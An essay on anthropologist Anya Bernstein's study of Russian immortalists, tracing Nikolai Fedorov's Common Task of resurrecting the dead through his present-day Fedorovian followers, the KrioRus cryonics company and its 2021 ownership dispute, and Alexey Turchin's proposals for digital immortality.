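# Anya Bernstein on Nikolai Fedorov's Common Task and its heirs among Russian immortalists

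## Fedorov's Common Task and Bernstein's fieldwork in Moscow

Anya Bernstein, a professor of anthropology at Harvard University, studies how people in Russia think about the body, time and death. For her book *The Future of Immortality* (2019), she did fieldwork among Russians who want to abolish death. Some practise cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later science can revive them. Others are Orthodox Christians who want science to carry out the resurrection. According to Harvard University's page *Anya Bernstein*, she asked what is at stake in these pursuits and what they mean for the idea of the human. In an interview with Eugene Kuchinov, *Anya Bernstein*, she explains her conclusion that Russia has no single "immortalism" (her word for every project of endless physical life). She also concluded that most adherents, religious or secular, want to transform human existence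 as well as survive.

Russian immortalists often mention Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian who taught that humanity should unite to overcome death and resurrect all its ancestors through science. He called this the Common Task (*obshchee delo*, also translated as "common cause"). Later writers cast him as the founder of Cosmism, a label for the Russian thinkers who linked the conquest of death with the settlement of space. Today's immortalists may owe a great deal to him or may only resemble him, and to tell which, one has to know what he argued.

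Fedorov was the illegitimate son of Prince Pavel Gagarin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)* gives 1829 as his birth year and describes his mother as a woman of the lower nobility, but Young (2013), in *Russian thought lecture 9 Nikolai Fedorov and the utopia of the resurrected*, gives 1828 and a peasant mother. Fedorov lost his father's home at four, when the prince died. As a young man he taught in village schools, then worked for some 25 years as a librarian at the Rumyantsev Museum, now the Russian State Library. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality*, he slept on a trunk under newspapers, ate no meat and gave away his belongings.

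In 1864 a young socialist named Nikolai Peterson sought out Fedorov at a village school, hoping to recruit him for the revolution. Fedorov told him that the French revolutionaries had thought shallowly about their own slogan. He argued that neither the freedom to follow one's whims nor an envious demand for equality makes people brothers, and that brotherhood has to come first for freedom to follow. He then explained his plan for universal resurrection, and Peterson immediately became a disciple. The encyclopedia entry *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)* dates Fedorov's oral teaching from 1851 and his longer writings only from the later 1870s. Peterson and another disciple, V. A. Kozhevnikov, published two posthumous volumes of these writings, in 1906 and 1913.

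### The argument for resurrection

Fedorov starts from the premise that the living owe their lives to the dead and have done nothing to repay this debt. In translated excerpts collected in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*, he asks each person to recognise himself as "a son of all the deceased fathers" and to accept a duty towards them.

Fedorov thought this duty required more than remembrance, which most people would consider enough, because the memory of a dead parent is not the parent. In *The Museum, Its Meaning and Mission* (English version 2015), he wrote that the living must unite to restore the dead in fact, not only commemorate them inwardly. He considered pride in one's ancestors worse than memory because it attaches to their achievements and is therefore a form of vanity, whereas someone who loved them would grieve. Dumsday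 (2020), in *Sergius Bulgakov's Critique of N. F. Fedorov's Technologized Resurrection*, quotes him as saying that people who grieve in this way will begin to see "the Earth as a graveyard". Fedorov was just as hard on the idea of progress. As Chepurin and Dubilet (2023) show in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, he called it "generational egoism" because it treats earlier generations as steps towards the comfort of later ones and lets the sons judge the fathers.

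A duty to raise the dead makes sense only if people can raise them, so Fedorov also had to explain why death could be undone. In his partly theological account, God meant human beings to govern nature by reason, but blind forces have governed it since the fall, and death is the worst of their effects. Death is therefore not "natural" in the sense that matters to a Christian, and people who accept it are venerating an enemy.

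Fedorov also had a secular argument. "Mortality is an inductive conclusion," he wrote. All our ancestors died, but no number of deaths proves that death must always happen. He held that death is a state with causes, which people can investigate. He answered the charge of hubris by saying that the accuser is the arrogant one, for claiming to know that humanity can never understand death well enough to control it.

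Fedorov's argument is partly right. Nobody in the nineteenth century had shown that death was beyond all remedy, and the fact that everyone so far has died does not show it either. But Fedorov added that accepting death as certain would mean abandoning one's duty to the fathers. That is not evidence that death can be overcome, because having a duty does not make it possible to fulfil. The argument about induction also does not address reversing a death that happened a thousand years ago, which is much harder than preventing one.

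Fedorov's remedy for blind nature was "regulation," in which human reason would direct natural processes, beginning with the weather. He wanted people to control rainfall so that crops would not fail. Chepurin and Dubilet trace this concern to the droughts and famines of 1876–1880 and 1889–1891, which killed vast numbers of people while he was writing. This concern also explains his preference for peasants over professors. He argued that peasants face nature's hostility every season, while scholars in towns are sheltered from it and can pursue knowledge for its own sake. He wanted scholars to ask "Why do the living die?" instead of why anything exists. Dumsday notes that Fedorov wanted them to stop being a caste and become a temporary commission devoted solely to that question.

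Fedorov rejected the picture of nature as an endless struggle in which the living displace the dead, but Chepurin and Dubilet argue that he did not simply hate nature. They point to a late text in which he describes the Common Task as itself natural, something that nature has created in human beings and that becomes conscious through them.

Fedorov thought the means for the work already existed but were in the wrong hands. He complained that soldiers studied every new discovery for its use in war, and that even roads served strategy and trade. *N.F. Fedorov philosophy of nature regulation and modernity* (2013) describes his insistence on giving armies peaceful work. He thought they would accept it because he believed people fight for lack of an undertaking large enough to absorb their energies, and the struggle against death would be large enough. He offered little support for this guess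 about motives beyond the size of the task.

Science and the armies would then work together to recover the dead. Fedorov meant physical resurrection, in which people would recover what he called "the scattered particles of ancestral ashes" from the soil and rebuild living bodies from them. For this reason, he objected to peasants moving into cities more than most critics of industry did. When peasants lost the land, they lost their livelihood and were also separated from the remains they had a duty to restore.

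Fedorov proposed settling other planets because the earth could not hold everyone who had ever lived once they were resurrected. He did not expect those planets to suit human beings as they are, so humans would have to change their own bodies, creating organs fit for every environment. He supposed that God had intended the first people to do this before they chose pleasure and let the capacity wither.

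Fedorov said little about how anyone would do any of this. One of his most specific proposals was to replace coal with solar power, partly to spare the miners. On resurrection, he wrote of turning the mass of the earth into a "conscious force" that would master the blind forces of other celestial bodies. Dumsday, a sympathetic reader, calls such suggestions vague. Rebuilding a dead peasant would require knowing which particles had been his and how they had fitted together, and the idea of a conscious force does not explain how anyone could learn either.

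### Avoiding the Last Judgment

Fedorov believed that God was acting through human hands in his project, though it might look like an attempt to do God's work without God. Dobieszewski explains that Fedorov distinguished two Russian words that differ by a single consonant sound: *voskresenie*, resurrection as something that happens, and *voskreshenie*, the raising of the dead as something that someone does. In Fedorov's view, Christ's resurrection is a mystery that humans cannot imitate, but they can follow the example of the raising of Lazarus. He therefore saw the centuries since Easter as a continuation of what Christ had begun.

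This led him to treat the biblical prophecies about the end of the world as conditional, in passages that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. If humanity unites in the Common Task, everyone will be saved. If it does not, God alone will raise the dead, saving only the elect and punishing the rest eternally. "I believe this literally," he wrote. Bernstein likewise says in her interview that Fedorov thought people could avoid the Last Judgment by doing the work themselves.

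For a believer, this means that failure would condemn most of humanity to hell. It also makes universal salvation depend on a research programme, and many Christians would object to that.

### Children who give life to their parents

The Common Task reverses the usual direction of kinship, in which parents give life to children and then die, leaving the children to take their place. Grown children instead use their knowledge to bring their dead parents back to life. New Lines Magazine sums up the idea as "giving birth to fathers, not children".

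Fedorov tied this to humanity's coming of age. He wrote that people are still minors because they cannot sustain or restore one another's lives, and that humanity will become adult when it can. He concluded that the living cannot become immortal unless the dead return too. His moral reason was that no person could be perfect except within a perfected whole. His practical reason, by Dumsday's account, was that the methods for keeping the living alive were connected to those for rebuilding the dead.

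In *I Hope the Russians Love Their Children, Too*, Borenstein argues that Fedorov's love for the dead leaves little for anyone else. Borenstein calls the philosophy thoroughly melancholic and finds in it only a future that brings back the past. This is partly right, since the obligations in Fedorov's scheme are all to the past, and children matter in it chiefly as future resurrectors. But Fedorov expected the resurrected to live in new bodies on new worlds and to act together there forever, so the past would return to a much-changed world. Fedorov's wording is also limited. As Dumsday observes, he nearly always writes of dead *fathers*, although he meant to resurrect everyone.

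Bernstein has written a separate article on the reversal. Its title, "To Give Birth to Parents", is broader than Fedorov's usual phrasing. In her 2023 curriculum vitae, the manuscript had the subtitle "Kinship and Resurrection in Nikolai Fedorov's Philosophy". By April 2026, when Bernstein (2026) listed it as forthcoming in *Social Analysis*, the subtitle had become "Kinship and the End of Orphanhood". In her interview, Bernstein already gives the core of a reading in which mortality tears kinship apart and Fedorov's immortalism aims first to mend it and second to preserve the self.

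Fedorov also thought that kinship could bring believers and unbelievers together. His main work, *Вопрос о братстве, или родстве* ("The Question of Brotherhood, or Kinship"), is a memorandum from the unlearned to the learned, and its subtitle addresses both believers and unbelievers. He argued that the time for disputes over doctrine was ending, because words and thoughts prove nothing. If the dogma of resurrection became a commandment, a duty children owe their forebears, it would leave the field of theory, where people disagree most. A priest and an atheist who disagree about whether God will raise the dead both have dead ancestors, and could work together in a laboratory to resurrect them.

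Why *only* this task? Fedorov's answer was that every smaller one divides people. A nation's cause sets it against other nations. The struggle over wealth and poverty, which the socialists put first, needs parties and opponents, and he thought that poverty would last as long as death did in any case. Death alone afflicts everybody, so its defeat is the one good that nobody can regard as a loss. (He expected a Russian autocrat to lead the work, which might have tested the unity sooner than he supposed.)

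Fedorov's argument is weakest where it moves from a common misfortune, death, to a common purpose, raising the dead. Many people mourn their parents without wanting them physically resurrected, and a Christian who waits for God to raise the dead may think it impious to attempt this in a laboratory. Still, the argument does not require faith, so a secular reader can drop the theology and keep a recognisable part of the programme.

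### Bernstein among the immortalists

Bernstein came to Fedorov through her research on Buddhism. Her first book was about the Buryats, a people of southern Siberia, and discussed the preserved body of a lama named Itigelov, whom local lamas jokingly called "our Buryat Lenin". She read about Lenin's embalming, learned that some of the people around Lenin may have followed Fedorov, and wrote a long footnote about Fedorov. She told Kuchinov that she then forgot about it for a couple of years.

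A course on the anthropology of death at the University of Michigan brought her back. While preparing it, she came across an article by an American medical anthropologist who argued that cryonics was a typically American practice. Its customers were mostly white men with technical jobs and libertarian politics, who described it as an investment in themselves and a kind of life insurance. Bernstein found this convincing. She also learned that the world had only three cryonics companies, two in America and one, KrioRus, in Moscow.

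She went to meet its staff in the summer of 2013. One of the first things they told her was to include the Fedorovians, Fedorov's present-day followers, who gather around the Fedorov Museum-Library in the same city. She had not known they existed and had not expected cryonicists to send her to them.

The American explanation only partly fitted Moscow. Bernstein heard less there about insurance and investment and more about kinship and care, since the first thing people did was freeze their relatives, and sometimes their pets. Fedorov's theory of kinship gave her a way to think about this. But a man can freeze his mother because he loves her, without having read Fedorov, and the likeness between his motive and Fedorov's philosophy is at this point Bernstein's comparison.

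Bernstein spent a year and a half doing fieldwork with the transhumanists, who want to use technology to free human beings from biological limits. She had grown up in the Moscow counterculture, playing guitar in a punk band, and had studied linguistics at Moscow State University before leaving for the United States, so she was not quite a foreigner in these circles. The people she observed and interviewed included the owners and clients of KrioRus, the Fedorovians, biologists who study ageing, technology entrepreneurs and amateur neurotechnology enthusiasts. She chose "immortalism" as her general term because "transhumanism" would have excluded the Fedorovians. She left out the shamanic ideas of immortality found elsewhere in Russia to focus on projects that rely on science and technology.

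Bernstein reports her informants' disputes over whether anyone can revive a body from liquid nitrogen or copy a mind into a computer, without judging whether the science works. She also calls herself "agnostic" about the story that Lenin's embalmers hoped to resurrect him, because historians have yet to examine the relevant archives. As an anthropologist, she is interested in the fact that Russians tell the story. Her method is good at establishing what people believe and say about where their ideas come from, but less suited to establishing the ideas' actual origins.

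Bernstein's "Freeze, Die, Come to Life" (2015) describes the various paths to immortality in post-Soviet Russia. "Love and Resurrection" (2016) compares two "crimes of compassion", a mercy killing and what she called a "mercy resurrection". In 2019 she published the book and an article on digital archives, and the book won the William A. Douglass Prize in Europeanist Anthropology the next year. She has since compared Russia with the United States in the University of Bergen's joint project Human Futures.

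The cryonicists introduced Bernstein to the Fedorovians, so from the start she was among people who already knew of one another. Finding informants this way will make the links between groups look denser than they are among Russian immortalists at large. Within that circle, however, the groups were in constant contact. Fedorovians and transhumanists argued and sometimes denounced each other, but Bernstein came to think that they depended on each other because they had nobody else to talk to.

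## The Fedorovians, who want everyone resurrected together

The present-day movement goes back to Svetlana Semenova (1941–2014), who trained at Moscow State University as a specialist in French literature and came to Fedorov through the existentialists. According to Filosofia's encyclopedia entry *Semenova, Svetlana*, she admired Camus and Sartre for taking seriously the absurdity of a life that ends in nothing. But she thought they gave in to it, because Camus's artist and Sartre's activist still die, even if one lives on in his works and the other changes politics. In 1972 she discovered Fedorov, who proposed to overcome death itself.

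Soviet censors had banned Fedorov's writings, largely because they were religious. According to *The Strange and Often Radical Pursuit of Immortality in Russia*, The Nation's review of Bernstein's book, Semenova first wrote about him in samizdat, typescripts that Soviet readers copied and passed around privately. In 1982 she edited the first Soviet collection of his works. It was also the first to reach a mass readership, since earlier editions had run to a few hundred copies each. She opened a seminar on Fedorov in 1987 and led it until she died. She and her daughter, Anastasia Gacheva, also published his collected works in five volumes. Russians who read Fedorov today are therefore likely to use an edition prepared by believers in the Common Task.

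Semenova raised her daughters to expect the resurrection. One of them, Gacheva, is now a senior researcher at the Gorky Institute of World Literature and runs the Fedorov Museum-Library, which occupies part of a public library in south-west Moscow. She holds open seminars there and organises the Fedorov Readings, a conference that had its thirtieth anniversary in 2018.

### Gacheva's speech at the 2012 rally

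Bernstein's book opens with a Rally for Radical Life Extension, which a few dozen people held at Moscow's Karl Marx monument in the autumn of 2012. Their placards included "Old People Should Live" and "I Want to Be a GMO". Her research in Moscow began the following summer, so she probably reconstructed the scene from recordings or participants' accounts.

Gacheva told the crowd that human mortality had been an obstacle to every social utopia. Communism had failed, she said, because "mortal man cannot be made happy." On this view, a state can give its citizens land, work and housing, but they will still lose the people they love and die themselves. The reviewer for The Nation drily calls this a novel diagnosis and lists the usual explanations, such as the command economy and the Cold War.

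Gacheva's argument cannot explain why the Soviet government fell in 1991, because people were just as mortal in countries whose governments survived. The argument is stronger as a claim about the limits of politics, since people would still grieve and die in a perfectly just society. But that does not show that mortal people cannot be happy. Many people say they are happy, and Gacheva would have to show that they are mistaken or that their happiness is worth less than they think.

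Gacheva also told the rally that "our body will become our cause". The line rhymes in Russian, where *telo* means body and *delo* means cause, and Bernstein used a version of it as the title of her second chapter. The phrase refers to Fedorov's hope that people would one day direct their organs as deliberately as they now direct their labour.

### A project, not a utopia

Fedorovians object strongly when outsiders call the Common Task a utopia. "This is not a utopia—this is a project," Gacheva says, in a remark Bernstein passed on to Kuchinov. A project gives people something to do, whereas they can admire a utopia, a picture of a finished society, without doing anything. In *Russian Cosmism in the ideas and the people* (2019), a book for general readers, Gacheva therefore presents the Cosmists as "projective" thinkers who understood history as a "work of salvation".

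Semenova also disliked the word because utopias, like most pictures of heaven, tend to be places where nothing more needs to happen, and unending stillness seemed to her too much like death. She thought people imagine perfection this way because in nature all change requires a death, so an end to dying seems to require an end to change. She expected the resurrected to go on developing forever without anyone having to die to make room for others, and called this "blissful becoming".

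But a project also needs steps, and a way to tell whether each one has worked. The Fedorovians insist on the word "project", which invites people to ask how far they have got.

### Why everyone, and why at once

Semenova adopted Fedorov's argument that only the struggle against death can unite humanity, because every other cause leaves somebody out. She applied it even to the world religions, which promise salvation only to those who accept their dogmas. A resurrection that excluded some people would bring back the division it was supposed to end.

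Resurrecting everyone also avoids having to choose among the dead. As Bernstein explained to Kuchinov, Fedorov saw a kind of violence in the way museums choose what to keep, and he imagined a museum that would preserve everyone. Choosing whom to resurrect would be worse, because somebody would have to decide who deserved to live, and every person turned away would be somebody's parent or child. Fedorov thought the living owed a debt to all their ancestors, whatever they were like.

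Fedorovians insist that everyone should be resurrected together. Kuchinov suggested to Bernstein that some of them seemed to put Pussy Riot, a punk group with some members who had received two-year sentences for a protest in a Moscow cathedral, last in the queue. Bernstein replied that this would be a peculiar reading of Fedorov, since he thought everyone would receive immortality at the same time.

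The demand is hard to take literally. Roughly a hundred billion people have lived, and if children are to resurrect their own parents, the work would presumably go back generation by generation. The Fedorovians' moral point still holds if "at once" means that nobody may be resurrected as a privilege while others are left out. Going in order of descent would not rank people by merit or money. But the first to return might still wait a very long time for the last, and the Fedorovians would have to say whether that is acceptable.

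### Whether Hitler would be resurrected

People constantly asked Semenova whether Hitler would be granted immortality too. According to Gacheva, she answered clearly that he would, but that he would be transfigured. Fedorovians say, half-jokingly, that Hitler would repent and so become a completely different person.

The Fedorovians expect even Hitler to return because they believe in apocatastasis, the teaching that everyone will finally be saved. The theologian Origen developed it in the third century and extended it even to the devil. The church never adopted it, and Bernstein calls it a "not-quite-heresy". The Fedorovians are so attached to it that they once spent a quarter of an hour teaching a group of transhumanists, including the convinced atheist Danila Medvedev, to pronounce the word.

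Fedorov never used the word "apocatastasis". Fukui, a Japanese scholar of his thought, notes that Fedorov mentioned the salvation of the Antichrist but did not extend it to the devil. But Fedorov repeatedly wrote of universal salvation and quoted the New Testament's statement that God wants everyone to be saved. Gacheva's *Апокатастасис в русской религиозно-философской мысли* ("Apocatastasis in Russian Religious-Philosophical Thought", 2018) traces the doctrine among his successors in Soviet Russia, including Gorsky and Setnitsky. The Fedorovians have given a traditional name to a hope Fedorov plainly held.

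The change in Hitler comes from transfiguration, the Christian idea that the resurrected are altered in body and character. Semenova used this idea when critics accused Fedorov of necromancy. She cited St Paul's promise of "glorious" bodies and argued that the resurrected would be nothing like walking corpses. They would live on sunlight and air, as plants do, and so would no longer have to kill to eat. She thought it absurd to give anyone such a body and then torment it forever. People whose earlier lives had left them unready would suffer while they changed, and after that nobody would be condemned.

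This answer is better than it sounds, because nobody would have to forgive an unrepentant Hitler or live next door to one. But if the man who returns is a completely different person, the Fedorovians have not resurrected Hitler. They have made somebody else and left Hitler dead, which violates their own principle that everyone must be resurrected. They would do better to emphasise repentance. A man can repent only of what he himself did, so the new Hitler would have to remember his crimes and recognise them as his own. He would then be the same person with a different character.

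It is also unclear what would happen if Hitler refused. A Christian universalist can say that God has unlimited time to persuade him. People who resurrect the dead by scientific means could presumably alter his brain until he felt remorse, but that remorse would hardly be his own. The Fedorovians have reason to reject this method. In a 2023 article on Fedorov's ethics and non-violence, Gacheva argues that the whole philosophy of resurrection rests on matching the means to the end, and a forced conversion would break that rule. Their answer about Hitler therefore seems to need either God's help or confidence that he would repent freely.

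Fedorovians generally regard themselves as Orthodox, but the Orthodox Church sees Fedorov's views as "nothing but heretical". *Nikolai Fedorov and technological resurrection, revisited* (2025), from the newsletter Turing Church, quotes that phrase in discussing Bernstein and reports that the Church objects to Fedorov giving human beings an active part in the resurrection.

### Semenova and the free place at KrioRus

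When Semenova was dying in 2014, the Fedorovians had to apply their principle to one of their own. KrioRus, the Moscow cryonics company that Valerija Pride directs, offered to store her body for free.

Accounts differ on who turned the offer down. According to The Nation, Gacheva declined on her mother's behalf because she wanted to stay faithful to Fedorov's vision of immortality for all. Bernstein told Kuchinov that Semenova herself refused, because she did not want to be resurrected with "a handful of chosen ones". The two versions are compatible if Gacheva passed on her mother's earlier decision, and the reviewer adds that Semenova held to her view until the end. Semenova did not object to cryonics itself but was unwilling to take part until it became a social practice open to everyone.

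By choosing burial over freezing, Semenova refused a place in a privileged group. A cryonicist could reply that her burial did nothing for people already buried and that, if freezing works, she gave up her best chance of revival for the sake of a gesture. But this assumes that people who are not frozen are lost. Semenova expected science to bring back even people who had been dust for centuries, so on her own premises she did not need to be frozen.

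Her refusal also bears on Aleksandrov's charge, in *On the question of the history of the formation of Russian cosmism*, that the modern Fedorovians' teaching is in essence transhumanism disguised by Christianised ethics. Semenova gave him some grounds for this when she wrote that the Common Task would suit even a world without God, since people would then have to create the divine existence that religions had only imagined. Filosofia treats this as her clearest departure from Fedorov, because it partly separates the raising of bodies from the spiritual change that Christianity requires first. Still, if the ethics were only a disguise, one would expect a dying Fedorovian to accept the free storage that transhumanists were offering, and Semenova refused it because of her ethics.

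### What Semenova and Gacheva add to Fedorov

Fedorov never explained how to tell which particles had belonged to which ancestor. Semenova looked for an answer in Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop who thought it likely that the soul stays with each particle of the body after the body falls apart. The particles would then remain related to one another, and nobody would need to collect every atom. She took the discovery of DNA as confirmation that each particle carries an imprint of the soul.

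DNA helps with part of Fedorov's problem, since geneticists can use it to identify whose bones they have found. But it does not do what Semenova wanted, because identical twins are two people despite sharing nearly all their DNA, and a genome contains none of a person's memories. DNA also decays, and the loose atoms that remain carry no trace of the body they came from. Filosofia adds the theological difficulty that if souls hold their own particles together, much of the initiative passes to the dead, whereas Fedorov gave it to their descendants.

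Semenova considered several possible routes to resurrection, not only DNA. She was open to cloning a whole organism from one cell. She also adopted the Belarusian physicist Aleksei Maneev's idea that the body gives off a "biological field" which outlasts it and preserves all its information, much as a radio wave travels on after leaving the transmitter. (Nobody has shown that such a field exists.) She suggested that memory might hold enough information to rebuild a person without any remains, and she regarded photography, video and computing as early, unintended steps towards this. With so many possible routes, the failure of any one would hardly have troubled her, and no discovery was likely to count against the project.

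She described resurrection as a labour of love in which "human children consciously give birth to their parents from their own selves", and did not think of it as mainly technical. The title of Bernstein's article on kinship, "To Give Birth to Parents", closely resembles her wording.

Fedorov expected an autocrat to lead the work, and Bernstein says that his present-day followers play down this reactionary side of him. Gacheva departs from him and speaks of something like Christian socialism. She told Bernstein that her family were no apologists for the Soviet Union, whose censors had made it hard for her parents to publish. But she values the way Soviet life encouraged friendship and mutual aid, and she remembers that it was "even shameful to be rich". The Fedorovians therefore have a clearer idea of the society they want than Bernstein found among the transhumanists, who told her nothing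 concrete about a future political system.

### Debate and practical work

The reviewer for The Nation describes the Fedorovians as "vintage futurists", many of them elderly, who study Fedorov's writings exhaustively, support research into longer life and do little practical work themselves. The lack of practical work is a more serious criticism of them than it would be of most philosophical societies, because Fedorov condemned scholars who pursued knowledge for its own sake, and his followers say they have a project. The reviewer also predicts that the movement will struggle to survive.

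One of Fedorov's admirers made the same complaint to their faces. As Bernstein told Kuchinov, he came to a celebration of Fedorov's birthday in a rumpled suit and said that an estate agent had cheated him out of his flat. Gacheva at once began looking for somewhere for him to live, but he wanted help saving the archive in his garage, which was due for demolition. He said that people could talk about Fedorov as much as they liked, but they had to *do* something, and that his archive was the real embodiment of the Common Task. Gacheva, her assistant and Bernstein followed him after dark across empty lots full of barking dogs. The garage was packed to the ceiling with bags of paper, mostly old catalogues from exhibitions of technology, and he slept on top of them.

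The Museum-Library had no room for them, but Gacheva feared what a refusal might do to him. She and her assistant told him that they could take nothing that night but would think of something. As director, Gacheva had to consider what to throw away, even though the museum is devoted to Fedorov, who wanted to keep everything.

The Fedorovians can reply that collecting is itself practical work. Fukui explains that Fedorov wanted people to gather the lost belongings that carry the memory of their ancestors, as a step towards restoring the ancestors themselves. On that view, the five-volume edition, the seminars and the archives are all part of the Common Task. So is the Fedorov encyclopedia, with an online version, which the Gorky Institute's programme lists as the main theme of the 2018 Fedorov Readings.

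This work continues. MCE's *Conference publications*, a list of papers for a Russian academic conference, includes one by Gacheva, accepted for 2026, on personal archives in a Fedorov library project called "Every person carries a Museum within". The project gives ordinary people the attention that museums usually reserve for the famous. It is still a form of remembrance, though, and Fedorov thought the living also had a duty to resurrect the dead.

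## The transhumanists, who take up parts of Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky

KrioRus, the company that offered Semenova a free place, began in 2006 as a way for activists to freeze their own relatives and pets cheaply. In a March 2026 interview, ForkLog's *Inside Russia’s cryonics industry*, Valerija Pride recalls that American cryonics cost too much and was hard to arrange from Russia. So eight enthusiasts found a dewar, a large vacuum flask for liquid nitrogen, and rented a small space for it. Pride, a physicist by training and a militant atheist, froze her mother in 2008. She had her dog frozen the same year, according to The Moscow Times' *Brain Freeze* (2020), which calls her Valeriya Udalova.

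### Caring for a frozen parent

The Nation quotes Bernstein's description of cryonics at KrioRus as "a form of long-term and intergenerational caregiving". The patients depend on people not yet born to keep topping up the nitrogen and then revive them. Reviving them would fulfill the duty Fedorov said children owe their parents, which is to resurrect them.

Some of the practice fits this reading well. Before KrioRus existed, a young man named Daniil Fedorenko told his grandmother about an American cryonics institute, and she willed him her brain. The Moscow Times' *Frozen brains awaiting their resurrection day* reports that she died unexpectedly on a Friday evening. Danila Medvedev, who later co-founded KrioRus, came to help. The two men could not buy the chemicals they needed because the shops were closed, so they asked a morgue employee to remove the brain and put it in dry ice.

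Pride and Fedorenko keep Fedorov's idea that the young should use science to save the old from death. They drop God and give up on resurrecting nearly all the dead, since cryonics cannot help anyone whose brain has already decayed. Fedorov also wanted children to resurrect their parents themselves, but a cryonicist has her mother preserved and leaves the resurrection to strangers. A client who signs up for herself is being prudent, but she is relying on other people's sense of duty rather than fulfilling a duty to her parents.

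Fedorov also wanted everyone included, and the cryonicists are uneasy that their business cannot do this. They told Bernstein that freezing ought to be a state programme, like medical insurance, and that they sell it only because conditions are less than ideal. In March 2026 KrioRus charged about 3.8 million roubles for a whole body and 1.8 million for a brain. Yet Pride, who runs the business, still hopes for what Fedorov wanted. In the same interview she cites him by name for the view that humanity's highest goal is to resurrect everyone who has died. Asked about Hitler, she says that absolutely everyone deserves a second chance.

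The business is small but growing. When The Nation reviewed Bernstein's book in 2020, KrioRus held 71 people from 15 countries, along with 19 cats, 10 dogs and a chinchilla. In March 2026 Pride reported 106 people. On 13 October 2026 the state news agency RIA Novosti cited Igor Artyukhov, a co-founder of KrioRus, as saying that 109 people were cryopreserved in all of Russia, out of 740 worldwide.

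These people may never wake. Evgeny Alexandrov, who headed the Russian Academy of Sciences' commission on pseudoscience, said that cryonics had no scientific basis and exploited people's hopes. Pride replies to such critics that scientists have frozen and successfully thawed a rat's kidney. That is an advance in preserving organs, but it does not show that a person's memories would survive freezing. KrioRus is also allowed to start work only after a doctor has pronounced the patient dead.

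### Orthodox objections

Orthodox believers object for a different reason. According to The Nation, they hold that the soul leaves the body forty days after death, so they think KrioRus is storing corpses. Some of the company's neighbours feared an invasion of zombies. The cryonicists answer that death happens in stages and is complete only when the body begins to decay. They think a person consists of the memories in her brain, so preserving the brain preserves the person.

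This is why KrioRus offers to freeze the brain alone. The family can then bury the rest of the body, with the signs of the operation hidden, and avoid a quarrel with the priest. Cryonicists consider this option "more advanced ideologically" because a client who chooses it accepts that the body is replaceable. Fedorov, who wanted to recover even his ancestors' dust, would have been dismayed. Pride says many relatives find it hard to part with the body, and some pay extra to put on a special suit and look at it through glass.

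Bernstein (2015), in *Freeze, die, come to life*, traces the conflict between transhumanists and the church to different assumptions about what a human being is. Better freezing would therefore not settle it, because a priest who believes the soul has left the body would have the same objection to a perfectly preserved brain.

### The fight over the bodies

Cryonic care has to last for centuries, so it needs an institution that will last too. Bernstein told Kuchinov that the transhumanists took stability for granted and assumed that someone would always be there to pour the nitrogen. Events at KrioRus in September 2021 showed that this assumption was risky.

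Alexey Turchin, a transhumanist writer and one of Bernstein's informants, described the events in *Valeria took neuropatients (including my mother's brain)*. The owners had split into two camps, led by Pride and her former partner, Medvedev. About eighteen months earlier, Pride had moved the stored brains to an undisclosed location, while the whole bodies stayed in a building Medvedev controlled. This time her people came for the bodies and drove off with the containers, but the police stopped the truck nearby and the containers went back. Both sides agreed that the bodies had stayed cold on the journey. Turchin then reported that the containers were leaking, and he expected the bodies to be warm within two days.

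He did not report whether they thawed. In a later post, *Kriorus update*, he wrote that the police had recognised Pride as acting director and owner of the containers. She had then moved three of them to an unfinished building in the Tver region, about 170 kilometres from Moscow. Medvedev took this calmly, saying that people often ask who will want these patients in the future, and here were people already ready to fight over them. But the leaking containers showed that people who want possession of the bodies may still fail to look after them.

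Pride told ForkLog in 2026 that she was now the sole owner, which ruled out further conflicts of this kind. Sole ownership also leaves the patients dependent on her alone, and she plans eventually to turn the company into a trust that would outlast her.

The dispute is consistent with Bernstein's reading, since families often fight over people they care about, but it shows that affection for a frozen parent is not enough to keep her frozen. Bernstein's "Love and Resurrection" (2016) had already described "alternative practices of caregiving to the dead" as legally ambiguous. Turchin blamed the same ambiguity for the deadlock, because neither side could take legal action without risking everyone's arrest. He said he was not upset about his mother's brain, but that his hopes had shifted from cryonics to digital immortality, the attempt to rebuild a person from the traces they leave.

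### A museum that discards nobody

Fedorov also wanted his museum to preserve everyone's traces. He objected to selecting what to keep, because a curator who throws out a dead man's papers has decided that the man need not be remembered. Bernstein describes the museum he imagined as a community in which everyone archives their own life and their ancestors' lives, so nobody depends on an expert's opinion of their worth.

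In *Life, unlimited*, Bernstein (2019) follows this idea among Russians who combine it with information technology. She calls their condition *arkhivnaia bolezn'*, "archival disease", a play on the philosopher Jacques Derrida's *Archive Fever*. Some wear cameras and record themselves constantly. Others hope to build an archive of genomic data from which science could restore all the dead. Bernstein argues that both groups have come to think of the self as an archive made up of genes, memories and electrical impulses. They keep Fedorov's refusal to select, but the self-recorders mostly leave out the ancestors because they are preserving themselves.

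Bernstein uses the garage full of old catalogues to show what happens when someone tries to keep everything. Nobody needed the paper copies, because their contents were already online. If Gacheva took them, she would have to refuse or remove something else, perhaps a family's only letters, but refusing them would mean doing to the man offering them what Fedorov accused museums of doing.

Scanning the catalogues would save shelf space but would not solve the problem, because somebody would still have to choose to scan them before saving some other garage. The scan would also leave out what mattered most about these papers. They were worthless duplicates as a record of Soviet technology, but they may have been the best existing record of the man who had collected them for years. Anyone who copies a thing has to decide what it is a record of. The collector had made such a choice himself when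 he filled his garage with catalogues instead of newspapers.

Turchin has tried to avoid choosing. He told Vice that he uploads his recordings without watching or listening to them. He has also buried some in the Russian countryside, on discs that are supposed to last a thousand years, in a can with a sample of his DNA. This only postpones the selection, because whoever digs up the can will have to decide which recordings reveal anything about him.

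### Turchin replaces atoms with information

In *Digital Immortality*, Turchin (2018) leaves that work to a future superintelligent AI, which would infer a dead person's personality from whatever traces survive. In *You only live twice* (2019), a talk to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, he named Fedorov as one of the first to propose resurrection by technology, but said Fedorov was wrong to think the key was preserving the same atoms. Turchin thinks the key is information, chiefly about how the brain is wired, and he treats death as the loss of that information and resurrection as its reconstruction.

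He then proposed a way to do this for everyone. The AI would collect all surviving records, DNA and archaeological remains, and use them to simulate human history from about five thousand years ago until the last person died. It would copy each simulated mind at the moment of death and move it to an afterlife like the one the person expected. It would skip the worst suffering to limit the cruelty of living through history twice.

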